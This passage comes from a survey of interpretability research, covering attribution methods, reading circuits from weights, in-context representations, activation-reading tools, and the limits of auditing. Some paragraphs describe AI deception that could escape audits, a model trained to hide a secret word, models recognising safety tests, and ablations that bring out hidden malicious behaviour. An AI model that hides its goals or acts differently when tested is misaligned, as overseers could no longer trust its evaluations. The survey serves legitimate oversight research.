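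A similar rule for the softmax accounts for the whole change in attention, so it avoids the error that flat slopes cause in attribution patching. Liang and colleagues also derived rules for linear attention, in which a model carries information forward in a memory it updates at every token. This lets DeltaTrace work on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines softmax and linear attention.

The next table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B. The test masks the highest-ranked input tokens in 20 steps and records how much of the response's score remains. A lower number is better because it means the score dropped quickly once the top-ranked tokens were masked.

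| Task | Information flow routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Look up eight keys | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Find eight values of one key | 0.205 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks, and FlashTrace had the best score on the other three, which required looking up several keys. DeltaTrace took about as long as FlashTrace run with one additional stage (11.4 seconds against 12.2 in total for 16 examples) and needed slightly less memory. The test suits DeltaTrace because it masks tokens in the same way as the comparison that DeltaTrace's scores are based on.

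Recovering known evidence is a more independent check, but the result depends heavily on the details of the test. Both groups had the model follow a variable through a series of assignments and measured how much of the evidence was in the top-ranked 10 percent of tokens. Liang and colleagues traced only from the answer and ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage.

| Method | Two steps, three chains: Pan and colleagues | Two steps, three chains: Liang and colleagues | Four steps, one chain: Pan and colleagues | Four steps, one chain: Liang and colleagues |
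|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 14% | 81% | 25% | 70% |
| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% | 23% | 71% |
| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% | 76% | 68% |
| DeltaTrace | – | 94% | – | 71% |

FlashTrace's large lead in its developers' test disappears in the later one, where both older methods do slightly better. On a set of 48 questions that combine facts from different passages, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts 87.5 percent of the time, DeltaTrace 85.4 percent and FlashTrace 75 percent. The speed of the new methods is well established, but whether they are more accurate depends on the task. Looking up eight keys remains difficult for all of them. FlashTrace recovered less than 8 percent of the evidence and DeltaTrace less than 14 percent, both close to the 10 percent expected by chance.

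Because DeltaTrace keeps the response fixed, its scores also don't show whether the model would have reached the same answer if it had written new reasoning without the masked text. If a passage contains a date and the model's reasoning repeats it, masking the date in the passage makes the sentence that repeats it much less likely. The probability of the final answer may hardly change, because the date is still in the reasoning. DeltaTrace counts the effect on the whole response, so it credits the passage.

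#### Agents and images

Agents, which act through tools over many turns, have the same problem on a larger scale. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each turn back to the earlier turns it drew on, then repeats the step from there. On TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, this raised the share of true source turns found from 18 to 87 percent, averaged over four models and two scoring methods. Most of the gain may come from working in stages, because a scorer that used only text similarity, with no access to the model's internals, also improved from 40 to 77 percent. Since matching texts can find many of the sources, a method that finds them doesn't necessarily capture the model's computation.

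*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason about images. On one benchmark, its method had a deletion score of 0.303, compared with 0.325 for FlashTrace and 0.367 for AttnLRP.

### What token scores leave out

For 36 + 59, a perfect token attribution would credit the two numbers whether the model carried the 1 or combined a rough estimate with the last digit. Perfect attribution would also credit a reasoning step that the later text relied on, even if that step misdescribed how the model found its value, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer.

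DeltaTrace's backward pass calculates a slope for every activation as it works back to the input. Multiplying that slope by the activation's change gives the activation's share of the difference. The same run could therefore assign credit to heads or neurons, but Liang and colleagues report and test only the scores for input tokens.

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, by Xu, Pan and colleagues, combines attention and gradients into maps of how each reasoning step depends on earlier ones, with separate maps for shallow and deep layers. The maps showed two recurring faults in several reasoning models. Shallow layers sometimes concentrated on the current step and barely used earlier text, and in deep layers the map scores gradually faded as the reasoning went on. The maps locate a failure at a step and a depth, but not in a particular head or feature.

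Each attribution graph provides that detail for one token. In the rhyming example, Lindsey and colleagues needed one graph for "rabbit" and another for "like", and connected them through the features on the line break that appeared in both. For a long response, researchers would need such a link wherever the model produced one token using something it had computed while writing another.

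## Whether internal representations can be read only while the system runs

Almost every trace of a large model so far began with a run on a particular prompt. Some people conclude that a network is legible only while it runs, which can mean any of three things:

- In practice, the weights alone don't show what a part of the network does.
- The network builds some of its representations from the prompt, so they exist only during the run.
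- Nothing shorter than the run itself can describe what the network will do.

These claims need different evidence. For example, a network could build a temporary representation in every conversation using a procedure that researchers can read from its weights.

### Interference between stored connections

Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between features without using a prompt. In a cross-layer transcoder, the direct connection from feature s to a later feature t has the same strength for every input:

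V(s → t) = (sum of s's write vectors for the layers in between) · (t's read vector)

These virtual weights, which the researchers also call global weights, were hard to interpret. One feature makes their 18-layer model say the name of a game, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

The cause is interference, which arises because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. In the earlier example of five concepts stored as arrows in a plane, neighbouring arrows have a dot product of 0.31 even though the concepts are unrelated. If two features are never active on the same text, the connection between them never affects an answer, however large its virtual weight. The virtual weight doesn't show which features occur together, because that also depends on the text.

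One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

corrected weight = V(s → t) · average(a_s · a_t) / average(a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the two activations, averaged over a large amount of text. Suppose a target has a virtual weight of 0.9 from a feature that is never active at the same time, and one of 0.1 from a feature whose activation is 4 whenever the target is active. The corrected weights are 0 and 0.4. After this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But the correction can move a tiny virtual weight to the top of the list just because two features often occur together. It also erases inhibitory connections in which one feature always keeps another switched off, because the two are never active together.

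Virtual weights are also easier to read when the task is narrow. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were readable. Features for one of the numbers feed features for combinations such as a final 6 and a final 9, and these feed features for the sum. This extends the graph for 36 + 59 to addition in general. But the researchers needed the 10,000 runs to choose the features, and the virtual weights leave out connections that pass through attention heads. The weights also belong to a transcoder trained on activations, not to the original model.

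One conclusion about addition can be drawn without running the network. A feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs, so its total input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equals its total input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect in a single step that a sum is 5, which explains why the transcoder contains intermediate features such as the one for 6 and 9.

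### Small networks read largely from their weights

Researchers have read much more from the weights of small networks trained on a single task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Adding hours on a clock is the same task with 12 instead of 113. Nine hours turn the hour hand by 270 degrees and five more turn it by 150, for a total of 420 degrees, which leaves it at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

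The network also treats numbers as angles. It converts a and b into sines and cosines, combines them to get the angle for a + b, and scores each possible answer c by

logit(c) ≈ sum over k of α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. A single frequency k would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer always reaches 99.8 percent of the maximum. The network uses five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer.

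Much of this is visible in the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding table and found only six frequencies of significant size. Waves at the five frequencies made up almost all of the table that links MLP neurons to logits, leaving a remainder of less than 0.55 percent. The researchers also examined the MLP layer's activations to confirm that it computes the angle for a + b. The predicted waves accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the relevant directions. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

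The weights were readable only because the researchers looked for the right kind of pattern. Networks that multiply instead of adding seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from applying the Fourier transform for addition to a multiplication problem. With the transform suited to multiplication, the embedding again contains only a few frequencies, and the network converts multiplication into addition using logarithms. For example, in remainders after division by 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Weights that look unreadable may therefore need a different analysis rather than a run of the network.

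A successful reading of one network may not apply to another, though. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same addition task.

### Proofs that cover every input

Reading the weights can also support a guarantee about inputs that nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

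The researchers multiplied out the weights and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. They used this explanation to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Arithmetic operations |
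|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also replace detailed checks with simpler limits | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a refinement that tightens the limits | 34.9% | 2 million |

The proof in the second row takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. It needs far fewer cases because it checks only combinations of up to three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. In this small network, an explanation based on the weights is much shorter than the runs it replaces.

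The guarantee in the third row is weaker even though the models are just as accurate. Gross and colleagues attribute this to parts of the weights that look like noise. Suppose a calculation has ten unexplained terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Many of them cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for a total error of 1. These worst-case errors grow as more parts are combined, which Gross and colleagues consider a key obstacle to short proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee. However, the models here have only one attention head, which makes them a very easy case.

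### Decomposing the weights of a language model

Parameter decomposition tries to divide a network's weights into parts that each do one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix as

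W = sum over c of u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent c reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. Unlike a transcoder, the decomposition stays within the original architecture, and it also works on attention layers. For example, one pair of subcomponents detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

An auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token. It must be possible to remove the unimportant ones in any combination, not just all together, without changing the output. If one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. This requirement also rules out a decomposition that stores a separate set of weights for every training example.

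A typical token uses only about 205 of the nearly 10,000 subcomponents that the decomposition uses at all, but these don't reproduce the model perfectly. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search but 40 after 320 steps, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, because such a search can exploit random interference that never matters in practice, but they expect that robustness can be improved a lot.

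As a test of usefulness, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model put an "o" in emoticons. The edit worked and disturbed other text less than a standard fine-tuning method trained on 10 examples, but fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. They chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result shows that such editing is possible, but not how often it works.

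The parts are made of weights, but finding them takes many runs of the model. Training compares the model's outputs with and without subcomponents on real text, and the importance estimates use the activations on each prompt. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for mechanisms that the model uses on a chosen set of texts, which makes the decomposition depend even more on which texts the researchers run. For language models, then, it works better to use weights and activations together as evidence than to choose between them.

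### Representations built from the prompt

Some information isn't in the weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 words with no obvious connection, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of the words visited on a random walk across the grid, and the model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. They averaged the residual stream for each word at layer 26 and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the layout of the words in the plot came to resemble the grid.

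Park and colleagues measured this arrangement by adding up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. The total was lowest shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. In another test, they put words on a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other in layer 26, as on the ring.

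The older structure doesn't always disappear. When Park and colleagues rearranged the days of the week on a ring, the two strongest directions still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the new order appeared in the next two.

The weights cannot show which words were neighbours, because the researchers chose the grid after training. But they may show how the model builds such a map. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Andy Arditi, who identified attention heads in the same model that copy what followed earlier occurrences of a word. He argues that these induction heads fully explain the result, without any representation of the grid as a whole. If he is right, a familiar mechanism fixed by training produces the temporary map.

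Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested this by mixing walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words. Both shapes appeared at once, in directions at right angles to each other, whereas the researchers expected simple copying to produce a blend. When they added the average difference between grid and ring activations to a run on the ring, the model's preference moved 45 percent of the way towards the grid. Adding random directions had almost no effect. They conclude that the model both copies and infers the overall structure.

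Their evidence for the second part of that conclusion is weaker. In one experiment, they copied late-layer activations from a grid run into a ring run, and the model then favoured grid connections that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But those connections could have occurred in the grid prompt, so copying heads in the grid run could already have put the right words into the activations. By one measure, the representations also matched the ring slightly less closely when the prompt was longer, although the change was within the measure's uncertainty. These results show that the temporary representations can affect the answer, but they do not show that anything more than copying produces those representations.

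A model may also make little use of a representation that can be read during the run. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the basic finding in four other open models. The models usually continued a walk correctly when the list of words was in their own response. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few intervening tokens, even though the grid was just as visible in their activations.

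The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and asked them to apply it to another word. The best accuracy was about 40 percent, on the smallest grid. Some models exceeded 75 percent when the coordinates of every word were written out, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models made little use of the representations in the new task.

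Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies a similar idea to safety in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argues that an AI system might deceive its developers without having any part devoted to deception. Several general abilities, each harmless by itself, could produce deception when combined with facts about a situation where deception happens to be useful. A search for a stored deception mechanism would then find nothing, and removing known deceptive patterns would not stop deception from being useful. Soares supports this with an imagined case, not an experiment, so it shows what an audit could miss but not how likely that is. His argument also raises a problem for run-time inspection, because a plan might combine familiar steps in a way that a monitor doesn't recognise.

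### Putting activations into words

Several new tools, including the activation oracles that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4.6, translate a model's activations into language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used one of these question-answering models to examine a second model, which had been trained to help a user guess the secret word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the word and the second model's goal. A researcher using such a tool doesn't need to decide in advance which features to look for.

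It is hard to tell whether an oracle's answer describes the model's internal state. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. If a prompt describes a tree and the oracle answers "tree", the answer may be correct but reveal only what a person could have learned by reading the prompt.

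The Jacobian lens avoids a second language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of local slopes. For every layer ℓ, they average the slopes from that layer to the final one over a thousand prompts:

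J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

word probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, norm is the final normalisation, and W_U holds the stored vector for each token. If an increase of 1 in some activation changes a word's score by 3, −1 and 1 in three contexts, the lens uses the average, which is 1. Averaging removes effects specific to one context, so the lens shows what an activation generally leads the model to talk about, but it can be wrong about an unusual prompt.

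When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, it showed that the model had noticed a bug in code or recognised a search result as an attempt to manipulate it. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that the model knew it was being tested. Ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before, which is stronger evidence of this than the words alone.

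In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the set of representations the lens finds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this set with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe. A computation the model can't easily put into words may therefore be as hard to read while the model runs as it is in the weights.

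### Whether any description is shorter than the run

The strongest claim is that some systems' behaviour cannot be predicted without working through it step by step, even by someone who knows every rule they follow. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the behaviour of a system's parts and its external conditions, but can be derived only by simulation. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, describes a similar idea, computational irreducibility, in which finding out what a system will do takes about as many steps as the system itself takes.

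Wolfram's best-known examples are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. In Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour was 1 while the cell and its right neighbour were both 0, or if its left neighbour was 0 while at least one of the other two was 1. The table starts with a single 1 and leaves out the zeros on either side.

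| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

A formula gives any step of Rule 90 without computing the earlier ones. The cell at distance x from the centre after n steps is 1 exactly when the binomial coefficient "n choose (n + x)/2" is an odd whole number. At step 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so only the cells at distance 4 are 1. The formula also shows that exactly 128 cells are 1 at step 1,000,000. Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 30 or proved that none exists.

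Arguments about neural networks often concern whether they can be explained briefly. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They suggest that a network's learning rules may be much easier to understand than the trained network. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubting that an enormous model has an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They prefer to study its high-level representations instead of tracing all its mechanisms.

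Rule 30 is hard to analyze because its tiny rule may need a very long run, whereas a language model is hard to analyze because it has billions of weights, even though it produces each token in a fixed number of layers, such as 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Wolfram's argument depends on the number of steps growing without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to a single forward pass. A forward pass may still have no short explanation, because the weights may contain billions of unrelated facts, but that has to be shown separately. The training code, the training data and the random starting values would together reproduce the weights, but they wouldn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

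Long generation is different because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a model wrote out Rule 30 row by row without mistakes, predicting its thousandth row without computing the rows before it would require a shortcut for Rule 30. If a general shortcut is mathematically impossible, no interpretability method can provide one. Irreducibility limits explanation much less than prediction, because "the model is applying Rule 30" would still be a short and correct explanation of what the model was doing.

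Some predictions remain easy. In Rule 30, the first three cells on the left are 1, 1 and 0 at every step from the second onwards, because each depends only on the edge of the row before it. We can therefore tell that the third cell will never become 1 again without running the system. Similarly, the 200-neuron circuit of Arora and colleagues predicts only which verb form a model will produce. An explanation can be useful without replacing the whole run, as long as it answers the question someone needs answered.

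The claim of principle is therefore too strong as a general argument against tracing. It is most relevant to open-ended questions about long runs, such as whether an agent will ever take a certain kind of action. Some of these questions may have simple answers, as the one about the third cell does, but nobody can assume they all do.

### Inputs that nobody has run

Reading a model only while it runs limits what an audit can cover. The small language model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, and an auditor can examine only a tiny fraction of them. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 100,000 prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than one in a million, an auditor would have to test about three million random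 prompts without finding a case. Even that would give little assurance about a behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, since a malicious user could choose the phrase deliberately.

A trace gives more information than the answer alone because it may show a mechanism that also operates on other prompts, but that the mechanism does so is an assumption until someone tests it. One reason Bushnaq and colleagues give for studying weights is that explanations based on activations may not carry over to a different kind of text. Their own decomposition also has to be tested on other kinds of text, because they trained it on a particular collection.

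Developers can also monitor activations after release. A monitor can examine every input the model receives, including ones no auditor thought of, but it does so while the model is already responding. To prevent harm, it has to detect the problem before the model completes the action.
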